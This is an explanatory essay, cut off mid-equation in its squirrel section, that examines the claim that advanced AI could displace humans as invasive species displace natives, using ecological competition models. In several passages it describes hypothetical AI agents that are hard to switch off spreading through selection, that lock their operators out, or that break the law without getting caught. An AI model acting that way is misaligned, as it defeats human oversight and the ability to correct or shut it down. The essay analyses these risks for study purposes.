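# AI as an Invasive Species: What Ecology Says About Competition for Energy, Land and Compute

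## The claim that AI could displace people as invasive species displace natives

An invasive species is a plant, animal or microbe that people have moved to a new region, where it establishes itself, spreads and does harm. Native species are those that already lived there. Since 2023, several AI safety researchers have compared advanced AI to an invasive species and humans to the natives. They describe how AI systems could enter an economy that people built for their own use, outperform people in it, and multiply until people have a smaller share of what they need, or too little to live on.

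The comparison is one version of what can be called the resource competition threat model, an account of how AI systems could harm people by taking energy, land, compute (chips and time on them) or other inputs, or by outbidding people for them. The harm doesn't require hostile intent, just as a weed needs none to crowd out a meadow flower. An AI-run firm could push up the price of farmland without considering the people who can no longer afford it.

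### Who has made the comparison

Hendrycks (2023), the director of the Center for AI Safety, makes an evolutionary version of the claim in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*. A table in an appendix contrasts his view of AI risk with one he rejects. In his view, there are many AI agents, which resemble living things more than they resemble an optimiser, and the table describes them as "selfish or an invasive species". He expects the harm to come through slow erosion, and he wants to prevent people from becoming "a second-class species". In the view he rejects, faulty training gives a single AI system at the leading lab a goal that it pursues to the extreme. The table calls this system an "idiot savant", and the danger is that it escapes and suddenly wipes everyone out.

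Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside (2023) also compare AIs to an invasive species in *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks*, using a thought experiment. They imagine a new kind of human who does not die of old age, gets 30% faster at thinking and acting every year, and can instantly produce adult offspring for a few thousand dollars each. (At 30% a year, such people would be nearly fourteen times as fast after a decade.) These new humans would eventually have more influence over the future than everyone else. The three conclude that AIs "could become like an invasive species, with the potential to out-compete humans". People's one advantage is that they move first, and Hendrycks and his co-authors think the race between AI developers is using it up.

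The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and his co-authors reached the comparison by asking whether people and AI might settle into an arrangement that suits both. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) first considers predators and prey. A predator that needs its prey would harm itself by hunting it to extinction, which limits the damage. The paper sets this model aside because predator and prey live in different ways, whereas AI systems "are explicitly designed to occupy ours", meaning the human niche. An invasive species with large advantages tends to leave the native in a "diminished role, if it survives at all". Many invasive species are also predators, so the two models are not fully distinct, but the paper's argument depends on the newcomer doing what the native does and having no use for the native.

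The invasive species comparison is related to the better-known "second species" argument. AI Impacts, which collects arguments about AI risk, describes it in *Second species argument for AI x-risk*. People control the fate of other animals because people are more intelligent, the argument goes, so more intelligent machines would control the fate of people. AI Impacts also records the objection that elephants are much more intelligent than moths, yet nobody would say that elephants dominate moths. This objection does little to weaken the invasive species comparison, because a weed can displace other plants without any intelligence, by growing faster or needing fewer resources.

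### Taking the jobs and taking the resources

The comparison starts to become imprecise with the word "niche." In ecology, a population's niche includes the physical inputs and conditions it needs to persist. For a plant, these are light, water, certain nutrients and a range of temperatures. For people, they are food, fresh water, land, energy and a tolerable climate. Here, "resource niche" means these inputs and conditions.

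When Bengio and his co-authors write that AI systems are built to occupy the human niche, they mean an occupational niche rather than an ecological one. Their reason is that AI does "things traditionally done by humans". An occupational niche is the work and the decisions through which people earn a claim on resources. An AI system that drafts contracts has taken over part of a lawyer's occupation, but it does not need her food or housing. It needs chips, electricity, cooling and land for a data centre, and she competes with it directly for only some of these.

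Other works also conflate competition for jobs with competition for resources. *Ten Principles of AI Agent Economics* (2025) describes humans and "survival-driven" AI agents as two species competing for economic opportunities, decision-making authority and computational resources, without distinguishing between them. Hendrycks treats automation, which displaces people from jobs, as a sign that natural selection favours AIs over humans. Yet his appendix defines AI agents' fitness in terms of resources: they gain it by using more free energy, or by having their information fill more of space and time. If a clerk loses her job to software and retires on a pension, her fitness in the biologist's sense, the number of descendants she leaves, may not have changed.

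To get from lost jobs to lost resources, the argument needs more premises. Written out, it looks something like this:

1. AI systems take over most of the work and decisions by which people now earn a living.
2. People who cannot earn have no other secure claim on resources.
3. AI systems, or whoever owns them, use the same inputs that people need, and use so much that supply cannot keep up.
4. Nobody with the power to stop the transfer does so.
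5. Therefore people's share of those inputs falls, perhaps below what they need to live.

The premise about claims is false of many people today. Children, pensioners and landlords live on transfers, savings and property, all of which are protected by law. So the worry must be that these protections will weaken once the people who uphold them contribute nothing. Scientific American's *Our Evolutionary Past Can Teach Us about AI’s Future* illustrates how this could happen with two countries run by AI systems, where people do no significant economic work. One country devotes itself to its people's every pleasure. The other spends less on its people and more on acquiring resources and improving its technology, so it grows stronger, may take over its neighbour, and might one day dispense with its own people too.

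Competition between states would supply both missing political premises, because it would erode the claims and put any government that defended them at a disadvantage. But this works only if looking after people costs enough to determine which state wins. In a very rich economy, food and housing for everyone might take a small part of output, and a state could provide them for a long time before a leaner rival overtook it. Even a small handicap compounds, so the scenario can't be dismissed, but it is much less certain than the automation it starts from.

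Hendrycks and colleagues themselves describe a future in which the inference fails because people are still fed. They write that even if society provides for everyone who has lost work, people could come to rely on AI completely and forget how their own civilisation functions. This may be a terrible outcome, and it is a form of gradual disempowerment, the slow loss of human influence as economies, states and cultures stop depending on human work.

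The inference can also fail in the other direction, because AI can take resources from people without taking their jobs. A data centre that raises a town's electricity bills has taken a little of the town's resource niche, even if every resident stays employed. Some researchers consider only resources. HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research's *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge* summarises a 2026 paper by the biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels. They argue that AI and humanity share resources, so an efficient self-replicating system will "sooner or later" divert some that are vital to human survival. TechRadar's *Experts warn 'evolving AI is like an invasive species'*, a press report on the same paper, lists the shared resources as energy, computing power and data. People could live without computing power and data, as nearly everyone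 who ever lived has done, so energy is the main concern. In saying "sooner or later", the researchers assume that an AI population would keep growing until it cut into the energy that people need.

### Competition, displacement and extinction

Ecologists distinguish two ways one population can limit another. In exploitation competition, it uses up something both need. For example, one plant may draw down the water in dry soil further than its neighbour can tolerate, so the neighbour wilts even though the plants never touch. In interference competition, one population directly blocks the other's access to a resource, as when a bird drives rivals from a nesting hole or a shrub releases chemicals that stop seedlings from growing nearby.

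Exploitation and interference both have counterparts in the writing on AI. A company that legally outbids farmers for water rights to cool its machines is exploiting a shared resource. Bengio and his co-authors also worry about interference, in which an AI system prevents people from switching it off. The two problems need different remedies, because new power stations or a rationing rule would ease an electricity shortage but would do nothing about a system that had locked its operators out.

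A newcomer displaces a native species when it reduces the native's numbers, range or share of resources. Displacement can stop well short of extinction, and ecologists still dispute how often competition alone has driven a native species extinct. The phrases "second-class species" and "diminished role" both describe displacement. The claim that humanity would die out goes further and would need much stronger evidence.

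Two species can also benefit each other instead of competing, a relationship called mutualism. *What would power seeking misaligned AGI actually do*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, puts mutualism first among the non-catastrophic outcomes for people and AI. Bengio and colleagues accept that such relationships exist in nature and between human groups, but they expect mutualism with AI to last only until the AI is strong enough to do without it.

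### Most introductions fail

Invasion biologists divide invasion into stages. People transport a species, on purpose or by accident, and it is introduced when it escapes or somebody releases it. It is established once it breeds and sustains its numbers in the wild. It may then spread, and it may affect the species around it. Researchers disagree about which stage a species must reach to be called "invasive". Jeschke (2011), in *What we know and don’t know about invasive vertebrates in Europe*, required substantial spread but not harm. Others count only species with harmful effects, which is the relevant definition for a comparison about risk.

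An introduced species can fail at any stage of an invasion, and most do. *What have we learned from aquatic invasions* reports that pet owners have repeatedly dumped piranhas into the Great Lakes, where the piranhas die every winter, though goldfish survive. Many other introductions fail because too few animals arrive to start a population. The US National Academies estimate that about 10% of introduced insect species become established in a new range. The share is about 33% for insects that specialists select and release to control pests.

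The best-known summary of such figures is the tens rule, which the biologist Mark Williamson helped to formulate. Under this rule, about 10 of every 100 introduced species establish, and 1 of those 10 becomes invasive. Jeschke found that the rule lacked empirical support, especially for vertebrates. He and Petr Pyšek later proposed a figure of 25% for plants and invertebrates, according to *Resident Parasitoids and Biotic Resistance to Invasive Species in Hawaiʻi*. Will Pfadenhauer and Bethany Bradley made the largest revision for plants, using distribution data on more than 12,000 species. They found that 17 to 25% of established non-native plants worldwide become harmful, according to NE CASC's *Revisiting the “Tens Rule”* (2024), a summary from their research centre. The rate was as low as 7.2% on some continental mainlands and as high as 33% on tropical islands.

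All these numbers are uncertain, partly because most failed introductions go unrecorded. The ecologist Daniel Simberloff has argued that tests of the tens rule are inadequate for this reason, and the gap would make introduced species look more successful than they are. Counting recent introductions has the opposite effect, because some species take decades to spread. Schmidt and Drake (2011), in *Time since Introduction, Seed Mass, and Genome Size Predict Successful Invaders*, followed 7,866 ornamental plant species that gardeners had brought to Hawaii since 1840. Only 5.3% had gone wild and 1.8% had become weeds. Among the 815 species that had been there for more than 80 years, the figures were 31% and 11%, so many of the apparent failures were just recent arrivals.

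These rates don't imply a 1% or 2% chance for AI, because they describe thousands of species that mostly arrived in small numbers with nobody looking after them, and AI arrives under very different conditions. One of the field's steadier findings is that establishment depends on propagule pressure, which is how many individuals people introduce and how often. *Dissecting the null model for biological invasions* (Cassey, Delean and colleagues, 2018), a meta-analysis, calls the number of founding individuals a consistent determinant of whether an alien species establishes. For vertebrates, Jeschke reports that propagule pressure and other ties to people predict invasion better than brain size does. This weakens the argument from intelligence, but it isn't reassuring, because AI has stronger ties to people than rats do. Companies run it in enormous numbers, pay for its electricity and replace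 its broken parts.

AI has arguably not yet passed the establishment stage of an invasion. *Quantifying levels of biological invasion* defines a naturalised species as one that sustains itself in its new range without direct help from people. AI systems that depend on human crews to run power stations and chip factories don't meet that standard, however many of them there are. They are more like garden plants, but that is not very reassuring, because some plants brought to Hawaii for gardens later spread into the wild and became invasive.

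### Natural selection among AI systems

Hendrycks's argument is about evolution as much as ecology. It rests on three conditions that the biologist Richard Lewontin set out for natural selection: individuals must vary, later individuals must resemble the earlier ones they derive from (biologists call this inheritance; Hendrycks calls it retention), and variants must propagate at different rates. These conditions don't require genes, so they can also hold for languages, car designs or web browsers. For example, Chrome's design propagated when Internet Explorer lost users to it and Microsoft built Internet Explorer's successor on the same underlying technology.

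Hendrycks thinks AI systems easily meet all three conditions for natural selection. They vary because companies, armies and private users want different things and adapt models to suit. He considers a single all-powerful system unlikely. They inherit traits because developers build new models from the code, architectures and training data of old ones, and imitate their competitors' best products. Some spread more than others because users adopt some and abandon others. A system can spread because it is useful, seems useful or is hard to turn off. In five years, a company is more likely to still be running an AI system that its daily operations depend on than one that is easy to deactivate.

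The formal statement behind this is the Price equation, which gives the change in the average value of a trait from one generation to the next:

Δz̄ = Cov(w, z) / w̄ + E(w·Δz) / w̄

Here z is the trait, w is the number of copies or successors an individual leaves, and w̄ is the average of w. The covariance term measures selection, and is positive when individuals with more of the trait leave more successors. The other term measures changes in the trait during copying, and is zero when copies are faithful. Suppose, with invented numbers, that half of all AI agents are hard to switch off (z = 1) and half are easy to switch off (z = 0), and that in each round of deployment the first group leaves 1.2 successors per agent and the second leaves 1.0. The covariance is 0.05 and the average number of successors is 1.1, so the share of agents that are hard to switch off rises from 50% to about 54.5%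 in one round. After ten rounds it is 86%, even though no agent has tried to survive and no developer has set out to build something unstoppable.

Hendrycks calls traits like this selfish in the technical sense that they spread an agent's information at the expense of others, with or without intent. He expects competition to favour them, because an agent that follows the rule "don't get caught breaking the law" has more options than one that never breaks the law, and will sometimes outperform that agent. He also expects the process to be quick. In *The Darwinian Argument for Worrying About AI* (2023), a version for general readers, he notes that fruit flies can show meaningful evolutionary change in fewer than ten generations, and that AIs could evolve even faster.

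People do most of the selecting among AIs. The economist Tyler Cowen argued in Marginal Revolution's *Does natural selection favor AIs over humans* (2023) that, at least in the early days, people will reproduce the AIs that please them, and that few employers look for a ruthless assistant. He asked for an actual model in place of verbal arguments. Hendrycks answers that people choose under competitive pressure. A firm picks the system that keeps it in business, which may not be the one it would pick without that pressure, and a developer who breeds unselfish agents can lose to one who does not. The strength of this argument depends on how much competitive advantage selfish traits confer, which Hendrycks supports with examples more than with measurements. The philosophers Boudry and Friederich, in *The Selfish Machine*, find the argument "not compelling as it stands". Boudry has since compared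 AI to domesticated animals, and *Reply to Boudry* (Müller, Steels and Szathmáry, 2026) maintains that even human-controlled breeding can go wrong.

This argument also doesn't establish the comparison with invasive species, because Lewontin's conditions can be used to predict which kinds of AI will become common among AIs, but not whether AIs as a whole will gain at people's expense. Yeast evolves in a brewery without displacing the brewer, and a weed can overrun a meadow without evolving. Hendrycks argues for displacement separately, by comparing the abilities of AI and people. Microprocessors run at least a million times faster than neurons, so an AI might have the equivalent of 11 days to think for each second that a person has. It can also copy itself at will, while people need nine months of pregnancy and about twenty years of upbringing to produce a working adult. These are strong reasons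 to expect AI to outcompete people for jobs, but they apply to land, water and energy only if the further premises about income, supply and politics hold.

### What decides whether a newcomer displaces a native

Ecologists who study invasions ask whether the newcomer and the native need the same resources, and whether those resources are scarce. Two species that both need oxygen, for example, do not compete for it in open air. For AI and people, the answer will differ by resource, and conflict is more likely over electricity than over food.

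The next question is whether the newcomer can grow when it is rare. *Ecology of AI Agents* (2026) compares additions to a population of AI agents with losses from it, as ecologists do for other populations. Additions come from deploying new instances or recruiting existing systems. Losses occur when agents run out of compute budget, lose access to resources, or when people detect them and shut them down. If agents acquire resources better in groups, there can be a threshold below which a population shrinks and above which it sustains its own growth. The initial number of agents, and how often people add more, would then matter as much as they do for fish in the Great Lakes.

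Hawaii's garden plants took decades to escape in large numbers, long enough that people could conclude they were harmless. Hendrycks thinks an AI system could adapt in hours. A fast invasion gives people more reason to respond than a slow one, but less time.

Winter stops piranhas from establishing themselves in the Great Lakes. Things that might stop AI systems from spreading include a shortage of chips or power, a cost their owners won't pay, a law, or a person who shuts them down.

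## Competition for a shared resource in the laboratory: Gause's protozoa and Tilman's diatoms

Ecologists have difficulty showing that one species declined in the wild because another took its food, since weather, predators and disease also change. The clearest evidence comes from test tubes and flasks, where an experimenter can choose the species, fix the food supply and watch many generations in a few weeks.

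### Gause's Paramecium experiments

*Paramecium* is a single-celled pond organism that eats bacteria. In experiments described in *The Struggle for Existence* (1934), the Moscow biologist G. F. Gause grew several species of it in tubes of salt solution, starting each tube with 20 cells of one species or 20 cells each of two species. Every day he spun the tubes in a centrifuge to make the cells sink, drew off the old liquid, and added fresh liquid with the same measured dose of one kind of bacterium, their only food. He also removed a tenth of each population, counted the cells and destroyed them.

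Grown alone, *P. aurelia* and *P. caudatum* both multiplied quickly and then levelled off. Gause compared them by total volume because a *P. aurelia* cell is about two-fifths the size of a *P. caudatum* cell. On the smaller of two food doses, *P. aurelia* levelled off at 105 units of volume and *P. caudatum* at 64. Doubling the food roughly doubled the volume of each species, so food was limiting both populations. *P. aurelia* also grew faster, with a maximum rate of 1.12 per day, compared with 0.79 for *P. caudatum*.

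When Gause put the two species together, both increased for about five days, until they were using all the food. The tubes then held about 65 units of *P. aurelia* and 25 of *P. caudatum*. After that, either species could grow only at the other's expense, and *P. caudatum* declined until it died out. This is competitive exclusion, the elimination of one population by another that uses the same limiting resource more effectively. In the first days, however, *P. caudatum* had grown slightly better with *P. aurelia* than alone, apparently because *P. aurelia* reduced the bacteria to a density that suited it. If Gause had stopped the experiment on the second day, he might have concluded that the two species benefited each other.

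*P. aurelia* was not the better competitor in all conditions. The bacterium in these tubes gave off waste that held *P. caudatum* back. Gause, Nastukova and Alpatov (1934) found in *The influence of biologically conditioned media* that, in other conditions, *P. caudatum* grew faster and *P. aurelia* was more resistant to waste. The winner could depend on whether quick feeding or tolerance of waste mattered more. Gause also paired *P. caudatum* with another protozoan, *Stylonychia*, which strongly suppressed it in a thin oat broth. In a denser broth with wild bacteria, the result was reversed and *P. caudatum* suppressed *Stylonychia*.

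*P. aurelia* and *P. bursaria* coexisted. Gause explained in *The Principles of Biocoenology* (1936) that *P. aurelia* made more use of the bacteria floating in the upper liquid, and *P. bursaria* of the yeast that had settled on the bottom. Either could live anywhere in the tube, but each had the advantage in its own part. Macmillan's *Competitive Exclusion or Coexistence?*, a textbook figure, shows that *P. caudatum* could also live with *P. bursaria* for the same reason. The same species could therefore die out or persist, depending on whether its neighbour ate the same food.

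Later work has complicated the explanation based on diet. *Did Gause Have a Yeast Infection?* (Pritchard, Porter and Montagnes, 2016) found that *P. aurelia* cannot grow on yeast and that bacteria had contaminated Gause's yeast cultures. This fits a difference in diet, but it leaves some doubt about what each species in the mixed tubes was eating. *P. bursaria* also carries green algae inside its cells, which make sugars from light. *Ingredients for protist coexistence* reports an experiment that paired *P. bursaria*, with and without its algae, with two other bacteria-eaters. The algae's independent source of energy allowed *P. bursaria* to coexist with them, whereas one species excluded the other when the algae had been removed.

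### The Lotka–Volterra equations and their four outcomes

Alfred Lotka and Vito Volterra independently developed the equations that Gause was testing. In their usual form they are:

dN₁/dt = r₁N₁(K₁ − N₁ − α₁₂N₂) / K₁

dN₂/dt = r₂N₂(K₂ − N₂ − α₂₁N₁) / K₂

N is the size of each population and r is its growth rate when it has plenty of room. K is its carrying capacity, the population that the available resources can sustain when it lives alone. The competition coefficient α₁₂ is the number of individuals of species 1 whose place one individual of species 2 takes. If α₁₂ is 0, species 2 has no effect on species 1. If it is 1, each member of species 2 limits species 1 as much as one more of its own kind would. In the thin oat broth, Gause estimated that each *Stylonychia* took the place of 5.5 *P. caudatum*, while each *P. caudatum* took the place of 0.12 *Stylonychia*.

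To find out who wins, suppose species 2 is alone at its carrying capacity, K₂, and a few individuals of species 1 arrive. N₁ is then close to zero, so the bracket in the equation for species 1 is K₁ − α₁₂K₂. The newcomers increase if this is positive, that is, if K₁ > α₁₂K₂. By the same reasoning, species 2 can enter a population of species 1 if K₂ > α₂₁K₁. Each condition can hold or fail, which gives four outcomes:

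| | Species 2 can grow when rare (K₂ > α₂₁K₁) | Species 2 cannot grow when rare (K₂ < α₂₁K₁) |
|---|---|---|
| **Species 1 can grow when rare (K₁ > α₁₂K₂)** | Both persist | Species 1 excludes species 2 |
| **Species 1 cannot grow when rare (K₁ < α₁₂K₂)** | Species 2 excludes species 1 | The starting numbers decide the winner |

Both populations also stop changing when both brackets equal zero. This happens at N₁ = (K₁ − α₁₂K₂)/(1 − α₁₂α₂₁), and swapping the subscripts gives N₂. *Phase Plane Analysis on Time Scales for a Lotka-Volterra Competition Model* (Streipert and Wolkowicz, 2026) shows that both numbers are positive only when the two conditions both hold or both fail. After a disturbance, the populations return to these values if both conditions hold and move away from them if both fail.

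Suppose two species have carrying capacities of 100, equal growth rates and competition coefficients of 1.5, so each harms the other more than it harms itself. They can coexist at 40 individuals each, but this balance is unstable. If species 1 starts at 45 and species 2 at 35, the brackets are +2.5 and −2.5, so species 1 rises and species 2 falls until it is gone. Swapping the starting numbers makes species 2 the winner. A native already at 100 would keep out small groups of newcomers indefinitely, but it would lose if somebody released more than 100 at once. This is one way propagule pressure can decide an invasion. It also somewhat supports Hendrycks and colleagues' remark that people have the advantage of moving first, though that advantage would help little against a company that could start a million AI agents in a day.

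The growth rates r₁ and r₂ do not affect which of the table's four cases applies. They affect how long exclusion takes and, where the starting numbers matter, which starts lead to which winner. Yet Gause attributed *P. aurelia*'s victory mainly to its faster growth, because his other numbers left the two species tied. He estimated the competition coefficients, 1.64 and 0.61, from how much food each species used. Multiplying *P. caudatum*'s carrying capacity, 64, by 1.64 gives 105, which is *P. aurelia*'s carrying capacity, so the equations alone would let any mixture that used up the food persist.

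The daily sampling broke the tie because it removed a tenth of the population each day, a loss rate of about 0.105, and a species can replace the lost cells only while enough food is unused. With this loss added to the equations, *P. aurelia* could replace its lost cells until about 91% of the food was in use, but *P. caudatum* only until about 87%. *P. aurelia* therefore pushed food use to a level at which *P. caudatum* could no longer replace the cells Gause removed.

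Vandermeer (1969) later grew every pair of four protozoa, including Gause's three *Paramecium* species, and found that the equations seemed to describe each pair adequately. But he had to estimate the coefficients by trial and error from the mixed cultures, so they described competition that had already happened. To predict the outcome before growing two species together, an ecologist needs to know what they compete for and how little of it each can live on.

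### R*, the lowest level a population can live on

The American ecologist David Tilman put the resource itself into the model. In its simplest form, a population grows according to:

dN/dt = N[rR/(K + R) − m]

R is the concentration of the resource, r is the growth rate when the resource is plentiful, and m is the rate at which individuals die or wash out of the flask. In this equation, K is the half-saturation constant, the resource concentration at which the growth rate is half of r, not the carrying capacity.

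The population stops growing when the bracket is zero. Then rR = m(K + R), so R(r − m) = Km, and the resource stands at:

R* = Km/(r − m)

Ecologists call the lowest level of a resource at which a population can maintain itself R* ("R-star"). A population on its own keeps growing and drawing the resource down until only R* is left. Another species with a lower R* can still grow at that level, so it draws the resource down further and the first species starves.

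The species with the higher maximum growth rate does not always win. Suppose the loss rate m is 0.25 per day. Species A has r = 1.0 and K = 4, so its R* is 4 × 0.25/0.75, or 1.33. Species B has r = 0.8 and K = 1, so its R* is 1 × 0.25/0.55, or 0.45. Species B wins because its R* is lower. If a few cells of B enter a flask where A has reduced the resource to 1.33, their population grows at about 0.21 per day, doubling in a little over three days. Once B has reduced the resource to 0.45, A's population halves roughly every five days.

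Species A would pull ahead at first in a freshly filled flask, though, because it grows faster than B at concentrations above 11. A death rate m above about 0.73 per day would also favour A, giving it the lower R*, because only a fast grower can replace such heavy losses.

Tilman, Mattson and Langer (1981) tested the idea on diatoms, single-celled algae that need silicate to build their glassy shells. In *Competition and nutrient kinetics along a temperature gradient*, they first measured how two lake species, *Asterionella formosa* and *Synedra ulna*, grew separately at different silicate levels. They then grew the species together at temperatures from 8°C to 24°C. *Asterionella* won below 20°C and *Synedra* above it, as the separate measurements had implied.

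At 13°C, *Asterionella* had a half-saturation constant of 2.1 micromoles per litre and *Synedra* one of about 5. At 24°C, *Asterionella*'s rose to 10 while *Synedra*'s stayed the same. With a loss rate of 0.25 per day, and leaving out a threshold that Tilman and his co-authors added to their model, these figures give *Asterionella* an R* of about 0.95 at 13°C and 6.1 at 24°C. *Synedra*'s R* is about 2.5 at both temperatures. Warming therefore changed the winner from *Asterionella* to *Synedra*, although neither species had evolved and the food supply was the same.

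At 20°C, the two species' measured silicate needs did not differ significantly, so the model could not predict which would win, yet *Synedra* won from every starting mixture. The theory does predict that starting numbers won't affect the outcome when a single resource is limiting. The species with the lower R* wins, so an invader with a lower R* than the native will displace it even if the invader arrives late and in small numbers.

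Two species can coexist when each is limited by a different resource. Tilman (1977), in *Resource Competition between Plankton Algae*, reported 76 long-term experiments with *Asterionella* and another diatom, *Cyclotella meneghiniana*, at different levels of silicate and phosphate. Tilman had already measured each species' needs and found that *Asterionella* grew better when phosphate was scarce, and *Cyclotella* when silicate was scarce. In the mixed cultures, *Asterionella* won when phosphate limited both species, and *Cyclotella* won when silicate limited both. When phosphate limited one and silicate the other, they coexisted stably. The model, based on laboratory work, also explained almost 75% of the variance in the two species' relative abundance along a natural gradient in Lake Michigan.

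Tilman (1981) tried every pairing of four species in *Tests of Resource Competition Theory Using Four Species of Lake Michigan Algae*, and the results often, but not always, agreed with his predictions. Many laboratory experiments have since tested the general claim that the ratio of supplied resources decides the outcome, and Brauer, Stomp and Huisman (2012) list examples with bacteria, plankton and land plants. Siegel (2020) notes that simple versions of the theory assume that all the species compete for the same limiting resource and do not interfere with one another directly. Sommer (1994) describes competition for resources as one of several factors that shape plankton communities, and even a diatom with the lowest R* can be eaten by water fleas.

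### Niche overlap and competitive advantage

Gause's and Tilman's results both suggest that a better competitor eliminates a worse one only if the two need much the same things. In 2000 the ecologist Peter Chesson expressed this idea in a general form, now called modern coexistence theory. The theory separates niche overlap, the degree to which two populations depend on the same limiting inputs, from the competitive advantage one has over the other.

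For the Lotka–Volterra equations, niche overlap is ρ = √(α₁₂α₂₁), and the advantage of species 1 over species 2 is f = (K₁/K₂)√(α₂₁/α₁₂). The two conditions for growing when rare then combine into one inequality:

ρ < f < 1/ρ

Both species persist if f lies between the two limits. Species 1 excludes species 2 if f is above both limits, and is excluded if f is below both. When ρ is close to 1, the limits almost meet, so a slight advantage is enough for one species to exclude the other. This was the case in the flasks where silicate alone limited the diatoms. When ρ is small, the limits are far apart, and even a much weaker competitor can survive.

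A native species can coexist with a newcomer and still be severely displaced. Suppose both competition coefficients equal the overlap ρ. The native has a carrying capacity of 100 and the newcomer has one of 300, so the newcomer's advantage f is 3. If ρ is 0.8, the upper limit on f for coexistence is 1.25, so the native dies out. If ρ is 0.2, the limit is 5, so the native survives, but its population falls from 100 to about 42. If ρ is 0.3, it falls to about 11, and if ρ is above one-third, the native dies out.

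Andrew MacDougall, Benjamin Gilbert and Jonathan Levine applied the theory to plant invasions in 2009. They pointed out that a newcomer can establish itself by being different from the natives as well as by competing better than they do. An invader's success is therefore a poor guide to the harm it will do. A plant whose roots reach water that no native can reach may spread widely with little harm to its neighbours, but one that takes the same water as the natives, and can live on less of it, will tend to replace them.

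The arguments for AI's advantage concern speed, copying and cost, so they bear on f but leave ρ open. If the advantage is very large, though, even a small overlap is dangerous. If f were 100, the native would survive only if the overlap were below 1%. AI doesn't eat, which reduces its overlap with humans, but people who expect it to be vastly more capable can't take much comfort from that.

### Where the needs of people and AI overlap

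Nobody has measured the niche overlap between people and AI systems, though we can reason about it from what each physically needs. Both get most of their inputs through markets rather than directly from nature. Markets ration resources by price, so outbidding someone for a resource has much the same effect as drawing it down.

Electricity is the clearest case of a directly shared resource. A kilowatt-hour that runs a server cannot also run a ventilator or a water pump. Human bodies don't need electricity, but a city of ten million could not keep its water clean or its food cold without it. The main difference from Gause's tubes, which received a fixed daily dose of bacteria, is that power companies can increase the supply. Competition is therefore sharpest when demand grows faster than companies can build plants and power lines.

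Server halls also compete directly with crops for land. The halls take up little space compared with farmland, but generating their power could take much more space than the halls do.

People and AI systems can both use sunlight, people through crops and AI systems through solar panels. Gause quotes the physicist Ludwig Boltzmann, who argued that living things struggle for the usable energy that arrives from the sun, not for raw materials, which are abundant. A four-tonne wheat crop from one hectare contains enough energy to feed about 15 people for a year. Under solar panels, the same hectare would supply roughly 50 to 100 kilowatts on average, enough to run and cool a few dozen of the chips now used to train AI. AI systems could avoid this competition more easily than people could, because a reactor can power a chip without using farmland or sunlight. The reactor would be an independent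 source of energy, like the algae inside *P. bursaria*. People could grow food under lamps, but this would take a great deal of electricity.

Only people need food, but AI systems could still make it scarce by taking the resources used to produce it. Growing wheat takes land, sunlight, fresh water and nitrogen fertiliser. Factories make the fertiliser mostly from natural gas, which power stations also burn.

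People and data centres share **fresh water** directly wherever the centres evaporate it to cool their machines. Data centres can also remove heat with outside air, sealed loops of coolant or seawater, though these methods often use more electricity. People need fresh water to drink, and must pay to make it where there isn't enough. The overlap could therefore be high in a dry inland town and close to zero on a cold coast, and it depends partly on how much the operator is willing to spend on cooling.

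AI systems and people depend on chips and minerals to different degrees. AI systems cannot run without chips. People use chips in phones, cars and hospital scanners, and would be much worse off without them, but human life does not depend on them as it does on water. Data centres and household wiring both need copper. Phosphate, which limited Tilman's diatoms, is mainly a human need, since crops can't grow without it and AI systems use little by comparison.

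**A tolerable climate** is more a condition than a stock that anyone can use up. The closest laboratory parallel is Gause's work on yeast. He grew baker's yeast and *Schizosaccharomyces* together in sugar solution, and both stopped growing while there was still sugar left, because alcohol had built up. Without air, *Schizosaccharomyces* made about 2.2 times as much alcohol for its volume as baker's yeast, and each unit of it reduced the room for baker's yeast about three times as much as a unit of baker's yeast did. One population can therefore displace another with its waste while food is still plentiful.

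Both yeasts stopped growing at almost the same concentration of alcohol, about 1.4% to 1.5%, so the one that produced more alcohol also limited its own growth. AI systems that ran on fossil fuels would be less limited by their own pollution. A sealed and cooled machine can work through heat that would kill a farm worker or a crop, and it doesn't need breathable air. If AI systems kept expanding with unrestrained emissions, they could damage the climate humans depend on well before they damaged their own operating conditions.

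These overlaps can't be averaged into one lasting value of ρ, because their effect depends on which input runs short. AI developers currently run short of chips and power long before sunlight or farmland, while hungry people usually lack money, land or water. This partly resembles the case in which Tilman's diatoms coexisted, with a different resource limiting each. But Tilman could turn coexistence into exclusion just by changing the supply of phosphate and silicate. If chip factories multiplied until chips were cheap, energy would become the main limit on AI, and after that perhaps the land and sunlight that also feed people. Removing AI's present bottlenecks could therefore increase its overlap with people, even if the machines did not change.

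## Grey squirrels replacing red squirrels in Britain

North American grey squirrels eat much the same food as Britain's native red squirrels, and where greys arrive, reds usually disappear. Competition contributes to the decline, as in Gause's experiment, and biologists long considered it the main cause, but a virus that greys carry seems to be responsible for much of it. In parts of Ireland and Scotland, a predator has since reversed the decline.

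### From a pair in Cheshire to 2.7 million

The red squirrel is the only squirrel native to Britain. Collectors and wealthy landowners brought greys over from the United States between 1876 and 1929, according to The Mammal Society's *Grey squirrel*. ShootingUK's *Grey squirrels* (2026) reports that the 1876 release in Cheshire involved a single pair. In Scotland, another pair was released at Finnart, on Loch Long, in 1892, and several more releases followed. Within 25 years, greys were established across nearly 800 square kilometres of Scotland, according to Wildlife Online.

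The British government's *Grey squirrel policy statement*, updated in February 2026, estimates that Great Britain has about 2.7 million grey squirrels. *Scotland's Red Squirrels* (2026), a status report by the conservation project Saving Scotland's Red Squirrels, puts the UK's red squirrel population at about 287,000, down from a high of about 3.5 million, and estimates that 83% of them live in Scotland. England has about 38,900 reds, on the Isle of Wight, on islands in Poole Harbour and in scattered populations across the north.

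These numbers are rough. Restore Our Planet's *Red Squirrels in the UK* dates both national estimates to 2018, and UK Squirrel Accord's *Red squirrel conservation* calls the figure for reds a "rough estimate". In 1995, four mammal specialists estimated that there were about 161,000 reds, according to Wildlife Online's *Squirrel Population*. Reds are unlikely to have increased by nearly 80% while greys were still spreading, so most of the difference probably comes from better data or different methods. The long decline is still clear, because reds have vanished from almost all of southern England.

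Saving Scotland's Red Squirrels reports that greys can replace all the reds in an area within 15 years of invading it. The national decline took 150 years because greys first had to reach each wood.

### How fast the greys advanced

The mathematical ecologist Akira Okubo and his colleagues modelled the advance in *On the spatial spread of the grey squirrel in Britain* (1989). They took the Lotka–Volterra equations and added movement. For greys (species 1) competing with reds (species 2) along a line, the equation is:

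∂N₁/∂t = r₁N₁(K₁ − N₁ − α₁₂N₂)/K₁ + D₁ ∂²N₁/∂x²

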